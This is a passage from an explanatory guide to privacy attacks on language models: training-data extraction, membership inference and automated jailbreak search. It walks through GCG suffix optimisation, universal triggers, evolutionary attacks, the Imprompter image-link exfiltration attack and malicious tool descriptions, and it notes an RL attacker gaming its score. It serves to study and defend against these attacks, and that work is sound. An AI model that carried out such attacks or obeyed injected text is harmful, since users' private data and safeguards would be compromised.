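Jayaraman and colleagues recovered nothing from the suggestions when each secret appeared only once in the training data. When each secret appeared five times, the attack worked with planted pairs but found nothing meaningful without them. Training went through the data ten times, so even a secret inserted once came up ten times, and one inserted five times came up 50 times.

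Panda and colleagues needed far less repetition. In their standard setting, the model saw the secret twice, and the second appearance raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. Success also depended on the secret's length. They recovered 21-digit secrets at most 1% of the time when the number appeared once, but nearly 20% of the time when it was repeated. Their model was over 20 times the size of GPT-2, and their attacker could prompt it freely, so the two studies don't give a single threshold for how often a secret must appear.

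Alice typed her number once, but the training data may contain it several times, because Bob's reply may quote her message and he may forward it to the hotel. These count as separate copies unless the provider removes quoted text. Secrets in automatic messages can spread further, since an invitation to a weekly meeting may put the same passcode in dozens of mailboxes.

In a large collection, even dozens of copies of a secret may be too few for an outsider to extract it. If the secret's share of the data is what matters, ten copies in 100,000 pairs would correspond to 10,000 copies in the 100 million messages that Microsoft describes. The failure to extract phrases planted 10,000 times in Smart Compose's training data also suggests that a large collection would need many copies. The danger is greater when someone fine-tunes a model on the mail of a single company or department.

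### Can a stranger still get text into the training data?

A stranger with two accounts can write both sides of a conversation, but the provider may sample only a small share of all messages, so the attacker might have to send many copies to get five into the training data. The planted messages are hard to filter out because they resemble ordinary text. The best of the four detection methods that Furukawa and Oprea tried caught 39% of the planted examples, and most of what it flagged had not been planted. Their attack was weaker when the attacker could only chat with the provider's model and had to let it write the answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, with 100 planted examples, this restriction reduced the extraction rate from 8.44% to 3.49%.

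The largest email providers now say they keep mail out of their general models. Google promises not to train Gemini on personal emails. In guidance updated in October 2026, it also tells business, education and public-sector customers that it won't use their content to train generative models outside their own domain without permission. Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Microsoft said it did not use Outlook content to train its foundational models. Microsoft did use data from the consumer version of its Copilot chatbot, but promised consumers a choice over this in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024).

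Promises about general models don't necessarily cover the smaller models behind individual features. Google tells users that it may use their data to improve smart features they have turned on, and gives the example of using aggregated Gmail data to develop Smart Compose. It does not specify there whether improving a feature includes training a model that writes text. What Google learns this way may remain after a user deletes the email or turns the setting off. The settings are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

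Microsoft says in *Use suggested replies in Outlook* that the feature uses a machine learning model to keep improving its suggestions. The model runs on the same servers as the mailbox, and no message content leaves the organisation. This would keep a stranger with two accounts outside the organisation from reaching the model, but it offers less protection against a colleague.

If a company fine-tunes a reply model on its own mail, the most plausible attacker is an employee. An outsider who writes to the company controls only the incoming messages, but the attack on suggested replies requires planting both a message and its reply. Two employees, or one with access to two mailboxes, can write both and then read the suggestions in their own inbox.

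## How much private data can be extracted from large language models?

Researchers have extracted thousands of real email addresses and phone numbers from general-purpose language models. In 2023, one team spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered over 10,000 passages of its training text, some of which contained personal details. Details that occur many times in the training data, such as an address in an email signature, leak most often. The main studies give no figures for card numbers.

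A general-purpose model learns mostly from public web pages, so it puts Alice's card number at risk only if the number appeared on such a page. Someone else might have put it there by publishing a stolen mailbox on a text-sharing site, and the software that gathers training data might then have copied the page. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that one such site, Pastebin, was the twelfth most common source in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-2.

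### Hundreds of memorised passages in GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 without knowing any secret in advance. They used the largest version, which has 1.5 billion weights and which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They had it generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, then picked out the samples most likely to be copies of its training text. For a third of the samples, the model started without a prompt. For another third, the researchers made its early token choices more random, and for the rest they supplied the first five to ten tokens from web pages.

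Picking out the copies was harder, because a language model also gives a high probability to trivial text, such as a repeated phrase. The researchers therefore looked for samples that were much more predictable to GPT-2 than to another program. One comparison used zlib, a file-compression program that shrinks repeated phrases well but can barely shrink a random string. If GPT-2 gives a random string a high probability, the model has probably memorised that string.

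The researchers checked 1,800 high-ranking samples by searching the web, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. They found memorised text in 604. The best method prompted the model with web text and ranked the outputs using zlib compression, and 67 of its 100 samples contained memorised text. Most of the memorised text was harmless, such as news, log files and software licences. But 46 samples that were not news named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

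Some of this text, including the usernames of six people in one online chat, came from a single web page. But a single page can repeat a string many times. In a test with links that one page listed repeatedly, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times and missed only links that occurred 17 times or fewer. Training went through the data about 12 times, so a link that occurred 33 times on the page appeared roughly 400 times during training. The smallest GPT-2 reproduced only the most frequent link, which occurred 359 times, and only when the researchers supplied part of it.

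### Ten thousand passages from ChatGPT

The GPT-2 attack verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that this figure was so low mainly because people had checked the output by hand. They automated the check, counting text as extracted if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a reference collection. The reference was the model's training data if that was public, and 9 terabytes of web text otherwise. They recovered between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences from each fully open model by having it generate a billion tokens.

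ChatGPT at first looked much safer. When the researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model ChatGPT used at the time, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to a copied sequence. Like the reply models that Jayaraman and colleagues attacked, a chatbot answers a message instead of continuing it. OpenAI may also have trained ChatGPT to decline requests for training text.

The researchers then found an unusual request that made the model stop writing like a chatbot and sometimes produce copied web text. With $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 distinct passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. They examined 15,000 outputs and report that 16.9% contained personal details that also appeared in the reference collection. The details belonged to dozens of people. Nasr and colleagues estimate that someone with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte of training text, but this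 figure is rough because they based it on results for another model.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published it about 90 days later. In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag the kind of request the researchers used. In their summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the researchers point out that blocking one request leaves the memorised text in the model, so a different request might still extract it.

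A further test supports this. The researchers took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had produced and gave it the text before the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot with ordinary prompts would have missed nearly all of this memorisation.

The problem extends beyond that one request. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo a chatbot's alignment training and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim book text from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and far less from GPT-4.1. All four models date from 2025.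 This is good evidence that commercial chatbots can still reproduce training text, but weak evidence about a private detail that appears once, because popular books appear on the web in many copies.

### Three attacks on one email

How much private data an attacker can extract also depends on what they already know. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) distinguish three tasks. Suppose the training data contains an email that says "____ will pay for the hotel on Friday", where the blank stands for Alice's full name.

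In extraction, the attacker has never seen the email and tries to get anyone's personal data out of the model. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with a name blanked out and must work out the name. In inference, the attacker also has a list of possible names and knows one of them is right.

The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on Enron emails and let the attacker read the model's probabilities. They excluded personal data that GPT-2 could produce before fine-tuning, so that a famous name would not count as a leak. The results below are for a version with 774 million weights.

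| Task | What the attacker starts with | Result on Enron mail |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model | 35% of the items produced were real, and they made up 7% of the personal data in the training mail |
| Reconstruction | The sentence with the name missing | The right name in 13% of cases |
| Inference | The sentence and 100 possible names | The right name in 51% of cases |

Someone guessing at random from 100 names would be right 1% of the time. With 500 names, the attacker was still right 34% of the time.

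To reconstruct a missing name, the attacker has the model continue the text before the blank many times and collects 64 candidate names from the results. The attacker then tries each name in the blank and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. This method also uses the words after the blank, which often contain useful clues in emails. An older method that used only the words before the blank found the right name in less than 2% of cases. When the right name was among the 64 candidates, the new attack chose it about 70% of the time, so its main weakness was that the candidates often didn't include the right name.

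Models that fill in blanks remove part of this difficulty, because an attacker can supply the text on both sides of the blank. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* attacks such models and also tests whether someone who knows a model's response can recover the private prompt paired with it in the training data.

### A plausible address is not a leak

Language models are good at inventing personal data. If a prompt ends with "please send an email to", the model will usually write a plausible address, whether or not it exists. Researchers can count the address as a leak only if they find it in the training data.

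In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models trained on The Pile, a public collection that includes the Enron emails. They compiled a list of 86,689 real addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers from those emails. Each test used 5,000 prompts, and the attacker could see only the model's output.

The largest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights. When the researchers gave it only blank email headers, it produced an average of 374 distinct addresses that were on the list, along with thousands that were not.

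| Model | Prompt | Distinct strings that looked like addresses | Found in the Enron mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Blank email header | 4,963 | 374 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Blank email header | 6,382 | 263 |
| Pythia, 70 million | Blank email header | 379 | 1 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Sentence inviting an address | 1,632 | 27 |

Without the check, the count of addresses leaked by GPT-Neo would have been about 60 times as high. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia would also have appeared to leak more than GPT-J, although GPT-J leaked more real addresses.

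These proportions differ greatly from the 85.8% that Nasr and colleagues confirmed among ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain personal data. However, Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs with 9 terabytes of web text and included names, links and social media handles. Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against Enron mail, so a real address from elsewhere in The Pile counted as unverified. Checking against more text produces more matches, but many were missing even from the 9 terabytes. When Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, while the automatic check had found 70.

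A match does not prove that the model memorised the address either. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model can produce a real one by combining a common first name and surname. This still exposes the person's address, even though the model has no stored record of that person.

A model can also attach true details to the wrong person. In one sample that Carlini and colleagues found, GPT-2 wrote a news article about a real murder but named the victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. An attacker who extracts a name and a real phone number together therefore can't assume that the number belongs to that person.

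### Repetition matters more than clever prompts

Makhlouf and colleagues also counted how often each address occurred in the training data. In the 315,000 outputs from all their tests, they recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 (about 27%) that occurred at least 50 times. The recovery rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences, then rose steeply. An address occurs many times when it is in a signature that appears in every message and quoted reply.

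Lukas and colleagues found a steadier relationship in their fine-tuned models, where personal data that occurred twice as often in the training data appeared about twice as often in the output. The two results are compatible because Lukas and colleagues measured how many times an item appeared in the output, while Makhlouf and colleagues measured whether it appeared at all. Lukas and colleagues also found that items that occurred only once in the training data could leak.

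Knowing some of the training text helped extract slightly more addresses and many more phone numbers. When prompts to GPT-J opened with the first twelve words of real Enron emails instead of the blank header, verified addresses per test rose from 374 to 413, and phone numbers rose from 76 to 180.

Prompts matter more when the attacker wants one particular passage. GPT-2 correctly continued "3.14159" with 25 digits of pi, but with 799 digits when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". Carlini and colleagues had found some passages using short prompts of web text. Those prompts did not reliably reproduce any of the passages, but the researchers could reproduce nearly all of them by supplying all the text that came before each one.

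An attacker can extract memorised personal data with prompts in a different language from the original text. Xompero and Zanzotto (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, translated the text around email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The translated prompts also extracted personal data, though the training data might have contained only the English version. In the multilingual models the researchers examined, different translations of a prompt produced similar patterns of activity, especially in the middle layers. A safeguard that recognises suspicious requests only in English could therefore miss the same request in Italian.

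### What more queries can buy

Sending more queries yields more data, with diminishing returns. Nasr and colleagues had GPT-J write 500 times as much text as in their standard test and recovered about 50 times as many distinct passages, over 30 million in all. Yet they had extracted only about 35% of a set of passages that GPT-J was known to complete when given their true openings. In the ChatGPT attack, over 93% of the memorised passages appeared just once in the output, which suggests that many more remained to be found.

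The share of false items also grows as a model generates more text. Lukas and colleagues tested a model trained on European court cases and found that half of the extracted items were real after it had generated 500,000 tokens, but only 30% after 4 million. By then they had recovered 23% of the personal data in the training text. The items a model produces most readily are the most likely to be real, so an attacker who wants only a few reliable results may do better to stop early.

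### Can an attacker tell which results are real?

Unlike a researcher, an outside attacker usually can't look up an address in the training data. The attacker can instead try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in that data.

In the GPT-2 study, for example, the researchers generated text without a prompt and checked 100 samples from each ranking. When they ranked the samples by GPT-2's own probabilities, 9 contained memorised text. When they used the zlib comparison, 59 did. Nasr and colleagues applied the same comparison to ChatGPT's output and called it highly accurate. But the precision they report starts at just above 30% when they confirmed matches by searching the web, which would leave an attacker with about two wrong results for every right one. At that precision, an attacker could narrow down a long list but not confirm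 any single item.

Membership inference can work much better on fine-tuned models. Lukas and colleagues trained comparison models on similar text and checked whether a sentence was unusually probable in the target model. This test scored 0.96 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on the court cases. However, it was used to tell training sentences from entirely different ones. Confirming a card number is harder, because the attacker must distinguish Alice's real sentence from one that differs by only a few digits. The exposure measure in *The Secret Sharer* makes this finer comparison, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

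The same idea can be used against documents that an assistant retrieves. Makhlouf and colleagues gave such a system part of a document and measured how closely its reply resembled the full text. Their scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across four sets of questions and answers, so a method that works well on one collection may do little better than guessing on another.

### What is known about card numbers

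Most of the evidence on general-purpose models concerns contact details. The search for personal data in ChatGPT's output covered phone and fax numbers, email and postal addresses, names, birthdays, links and social media handles. Makhlouf and colleagues looked for email addresses and phone numbers. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which fine-tunes models of up to 8 billion weights on the Enron mail, adds only names to those two types. The main automatic check would catch a card number only if the model also copied much of the surrounding text, because the check requires 50 matching tokens and sixteen digits take up far fewer.

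Card numbers may still be at risk despite the lack of figures. Carlini and colleagues found 21 random sequences in GPT-2's output that they estimated to contain at least 50 bits of randomness. A sixteen-digit number contains about 53 bits if every digit is random, but a card number contains less because cards from one bank share their first digits and the last is a check digit. GPT-2 had therefore memorised strings about as hard to guess as a card number. One was 87 characters long and came from a single document, which repeated it ten times. Training made 12 passes through the data, so the model processed the string about 120 times.

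The Enron experiment in *The Secret Sharer* showed that smaller models trained on narrower data have memorised card numbers. But attackers lack the main advantage they have with email addresses, because people don't put card numbers in their signatures. If Alice's card number appeared once in a general-purpose model's training data, the closest available comparison is the 564 Enron phone numbers that also appeared once. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 8 of them across all their tests. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, since a phone number has only ten digits and colleagues' numbers often begin with the same ones.

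A lucky guess is far less likely with a sixteen-digit card number. Someone who knows the first six digits and calculates the check digit still has nine digits to find, which leaves a billion possibilities. A model that writes out a real card number in full has therefore almost certainly memorised it. The attacker still has to recognise the number as real, and passing the check-digit test is weak evidence because one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes.

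## How are inputs found that make a text model misbehave?

Attackers find these inputs by trial and error, and software can automate most of the process. A program changes part of a text, measures how much closer the model comes to the output the attacker wants, keeps the changes that help and repeats. If the program has the model's weights, it can also calculate which changes are worth trying. In 2023 this method produced strings of apparent nonsense that made several commercial chatbots answer harmful requests. In 2024 it produced text that made a chatbot send personal details from a conversation to an outside server. Automated attacks on the leading models of 2026 succeed in only a small share of attempts, but attackers can easily repeat them.

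### Searching for the right tokens

An attacker who wants a particular output can search for the input that makes it most probable. Let q be text that stays fixed, such as a request the model would normally refuse. Let s be the text the attacker can choose, and y the output the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for the s with the lowest loss:

loss(s) = −log Pr(y | q, s)

This is the log-perplexity from *The Secret Sharer*, but the attacker now fixes the output and searches for the input.

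Nobody can try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Even testing every way to replace a single token in one such sequence would take a million runs of the model.

Attacks on image classifiers slightly change thousands of pixel values in whatever direction helps. This method doesn't work directly on text because tokens have no in-between values. A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A program could adjust those numbers, but the result would almost never match the vector of a real token, so the attacker would have nothing to type.

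### Predicting the effect of a word swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used small changes to predict the effect of large ones. Their method relies on the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would change if each number in a token's vector rose slightly. Software can calculate the gradient for every position in the text by running the model once and then working backwards through the same calculation. For words, the estimate is:

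estimated change in loss = (new word's vector − old word's vector) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose a classifier scores hotel reviews and labels a review positive if its score is above 1. An attacker wants to lower the score of the review "The room was fine". Each word has a vector of two numbers, a and b, and the review's score is a² + b for its last word. The vector for "fine" is (1, 1), so the review scores 2. The gradient at that point is (2, 1), because a small rise in a increases the score twice as fast as the same rise in b.

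| New word | Vector | Difference from "fine" | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | +2 | +3 |
| quiet | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| plain | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −3 | −2 |
| old | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | −4 | 0 |

Replacing "fine" with "plain" lowers the score to 0 and turns the label negative, but "old" ranks first by the estimate, even though that swap would leave the score at 2. The estimate is wrong because the gradient gives only the slope at "fine", and the slope changes on the way to "old". Later methods therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then run the model on them.

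Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly swapped single characters in news articles that a model sorted into four topics. By changing up to 10% of an article's characters, they got the model to give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of cases. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Swapping whole words was much harder, because a swap such as "good" for "bad" changes the review's meaning. The researchers replaced a word only with one that had a similar vector and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could fool a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

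### One trigger for many inputs

An attacker often doesn't know what other text the model will read. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks for short strings that would make a model misbehave when placed in front of any input. The method doesn't change the original text and puts no limit on how strange the added words can look.

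The search program starts with a placeholder such as "the" repeated several times. It averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, uses the HotFlip estimate to find promising replacements for each token, and keeps those that lower the average loss. Adding three words to positive reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

The researchers also attacked the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. They wrote 30 racist statements and searched for a trigger that made such statements more probable. The search produced a nonsensical string of six tokens. Of 100 samples generated with it, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. One of the tokens named a racial group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples.

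The same trigger string worked on a version of GPT-2 three times the size, where 58% of outputs were explicitly racist. An attacker can therefore build a trigger on one model and use it against another whose weights they can't access.

Some triggers exploited patterns in the training data. For a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicted another, the most effective trigger words were those that people had often used when writing contradictions for its training set. The GPT-2 trigger had no such explanation. It was also easy to spot, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to human readers.

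### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and automated searches had not reliably overcome this training. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) succeeded with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

The attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make the reply start by agreeing, for example with "Sure, here is a fake bank notice". The attacker doesn't specify the rest of the reply, because many different answers would be useful. Once the model has written this opening, it is likely to continue with the notice itself. Aiming only for the word "Sure" would be too loose, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke could also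 produce a reply that starts with "Sure".

Each step of the search changes one token:

1. For each of the 20 positions, the program uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It picks 512 of these at random.
3. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and calculates the exact loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again.

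Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so a single suffix could take 256,000 runs of the model. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same, but at each step it chose in advance a single position to change. In a test that required the open model Vicuna-7B to write an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

To find a suffix that works for many requests, the program adds up the losses for 25 requests. It includes each new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix built this way for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, also worked on 84% of 100 new requests.

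Zou and colleagues then built suffixes using Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, and tested them on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The table gives the success rates on 388 harmful requests.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
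| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked, which is a suitable measure for an attacker who can try more than once. The researchers suggest that the attack worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. More computation did not always help. In one run, success on other models rose during the first half of the search, then fell as the suffix became too specialised to the models used to build it.

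Rates like these also depend on how researchers judge success. Zou and colleagues define it as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which a person may have to assess. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows their procedure, counts every reply as a success unless it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This rule can count a useless answer as a success and miss a harmful one that happens to contain the word "illegal".

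### Searching without the model's weights

GCG needs the weights of the target model or of a similar one. Other search methods don't, but they follow much the same cycle of proposing text, scoring it and keeping the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods. The researchers consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on readable text.

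Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attack texts and repeatedly varies the best ones. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, a language model reads earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new ones. A second model scores each from 1 to 10, because a record of success or failure would not show whether a failed attempt had come close. Tree search is similar, but it branches from each promising text and abandons weak branches. Both methods can work using only the target's replies. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the evolutionary search eventually succeeded in every test scenario, typically after 13 queries. The scenarios tested indirect prompt injection, for example by planting text to make an assistant send an email.

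Reinforcement learning can train one language model to attack another. Nasr and colleagues had the attacker model write an attack, receive the target's reply and a score, and revise the attack over five rounds. After many such sessions, the training software adjusts the attacker's weights to make its most successful wording more probable. This method requires an attacker model that can be trained, but the target can in principle remain closed. In practice, the researchers often based the score on the probability that the target gave to the wanted text, which many products hide. The scores can also be misleading. In one test, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times because this raised its score, although doing so revealed little about whether the defence worked.

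To find such inputs, people need only be able to enter text and see the result. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares the combined results of many people with one run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

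A larger contest shows how much the success rate depends on whether one attempt or many are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection by 464 people. To succeed, an attack had to trigger a specific action and leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all 13 models failed at least once. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of one success. Participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

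### Optimised text that steals personal data

GCG was designed to make models give harmful answers, but the same search can also find text that makes them leak data. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used it to make chatbots collect personal details from a conversation and send them to an outside server.

The attack's main targets were LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. Both could display images from the web. If the model writes an image link, the user's browser contacts the server named in the link to fetch the picture. The attack made the model put the user's details into the link, so the request for the picture delivered them to the attacker. In LeChat, the picture was a single transparent pixel, and the user saw only an empty reply.

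A link containing a user's personal details is a harder target than "Sure, here is", because the right output differs for every conversation and one wrong character can break the link. Fu and colleagues took 24 conversations about matters such as job and visa applications, marked the personal details, and wrote the link that the model should produce for each. They then searched for one text that made all these links probable, giving extra weight to the part of the link that never changes. They started from a plain English instruction and restricted the replacement tokens so that the result became unreadable. Most searches took less than a day, and those for the two smaller models ran on a single graphics card.

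The researchers built the attacks on open models from the same families as the products, then tested them on the products with 25 new conversations, making one attempt in each. They also tested a plain English instruction with the same aim.

| Product and attack | Produced a working link | Share of sent items that were personal details | Share of the user's details sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimised text | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
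| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, optimised text | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The last two columns cover only attempts that produced a working link. When failed attempts are included, the optimised text leaked about 41% of users' details from LeChat, and the plain English version about 21%. The search therefore roughly doubled the leak, mainly by making the model produce the link every time. It also hid the text's purpose, which anyone could have recognised in the English version.

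Texts that worked on an open model did not always work on the product. Another optimised text extracted some personal details from the open version of ChatGLM but none from the product. The researchers suspect that the product ran a larger and quite different model.

They also built their own agent on Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, and used optimised text to make it send keywords from conversations. The agent made a correctly formed request in about 80% of cases. Altered images achieved similar rates on a small Google model that can read pictures.

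Fu and colleagues started from an instruction that asked for card numbers as well as names and contact details, but they don't report how often the attack captured a card number. In their tests, the hostile text was the user's own message, as if the user had copied it from a website that shares prompts. They suggest that an attacker could email the text instead, but they did not test this.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the attack on 9 September 2024. Four days later, Mistral stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside addresses, and the researchers confirmed that this blocked the attack. The fix closed the route the data left by, so the model did not need to recognise the hostile text.

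### Automated attacks on models in 2026

*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats GCG as a representative attack of its kind, and researchers are still improving it. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, argue that averaging the loss over many requests lets the easy ones dominate, and that one long search misses good suffixes elsewhere. They run several short searches and continue only the promising ones, which raises success rates and saves time. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI systems doing automated research discovered attack algorithms better than the previous best.

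On the newest commercial models, attacks written in ordinary language have the best-documented results. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested automated attacks for harmful output on three Claude models. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. A single persuasive message, with no feedback or further search, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, a full tree search raised the success rate by at most one percentage point. On the other two models, attacks that adapted to the replies succeeded most often. The newer Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Fable 5, so an update can undo earlier progress.

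Attacks that disguise a request by a fixed rule, without adapting to the model's reply, now almost never work. In about 50,000 attempts on each model, they produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5.

In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacking model talked to its target over several turns. The attacker made Claude Opus 4.6 misbehave in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models. But three of the four successful attacks worked on the first message, so how the attacker presented the request usually mattered more than its persistence. The attacker also sometimes refused to write an attack, so Gemini faced fewer attacks.

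A successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily make the model less useful to the attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that, under nearly all of them, the strongest model, Opus 4.6, lost little of its ability to answer biology questions. Most of these jailbreaks can't get past the separate filters that now protect commercial models, but the strongest known attacks can.

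For data theft, attackers have also moved from nonsense strings to plausible text. In *ContextLeak* (2026), a language model writes the name and description of a malicious tool, which an agent reads when deciding which tools to use. The description makes the tool seem like a normal part of the agent's work and makes private information seem necessary for the tool to work correctly. The agent then supplies that information when it calls the tool. The text contains no direct instruction to reveal data, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands or random characters could easily miss it.

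## How do attacks on text differ from attacks on images?

An attacker can fool an image classifier by slightly changing thousands of pixel values, often with no visible effect. In text, every change visibly alters at least one character, and programs are worse at finding changes that work. But someone who emails an assistant writes the whole message, so they don't need to keep changes small. This also makes text attacks harder to defend against, because nobody can describe in advance every email an attacker might send.

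### The fast gradient sign method

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each usually stored as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. An image classifier takes these numbers and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to make one in a single step, called the fast gradient sign method:

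altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. For each value in the image, the sign function reduces the gradient to +1 if raising the value would increase the loss and −1 if it would reduce it. The attacker then moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. Researchers commonly limit the change to each value to 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which is about 3% of the range.

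Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 brightness values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is above 0 and "dog" if it is below. A photograph of a cat scores 300. To increase the loss, the attacker has to lower this score, so they subtract 8 from each value with a positive weight and add 8 to each value with a negative weight.

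| Weight | Value before | Value after | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 120 | 112 | −0.08 |
| −0.01 | 64 | 72 | −0.08 |
| +0.01 | 200 | 192 | −0.08 |
| All 10,000 values | | | −800 |

The new score is −500, so the classifier outputs "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to this simple case for tiny changes to add up in the same way. They changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda with ε at about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They also altered images of handwritten digits with a much larger ε, a quarter of the full range, which left the digits readable to people. A network got 89.4% of these images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

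Later attacks take several smaller steps, recalculate the gradient each time, and cut back any value that exceeds the limit. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), this works better than a single step.

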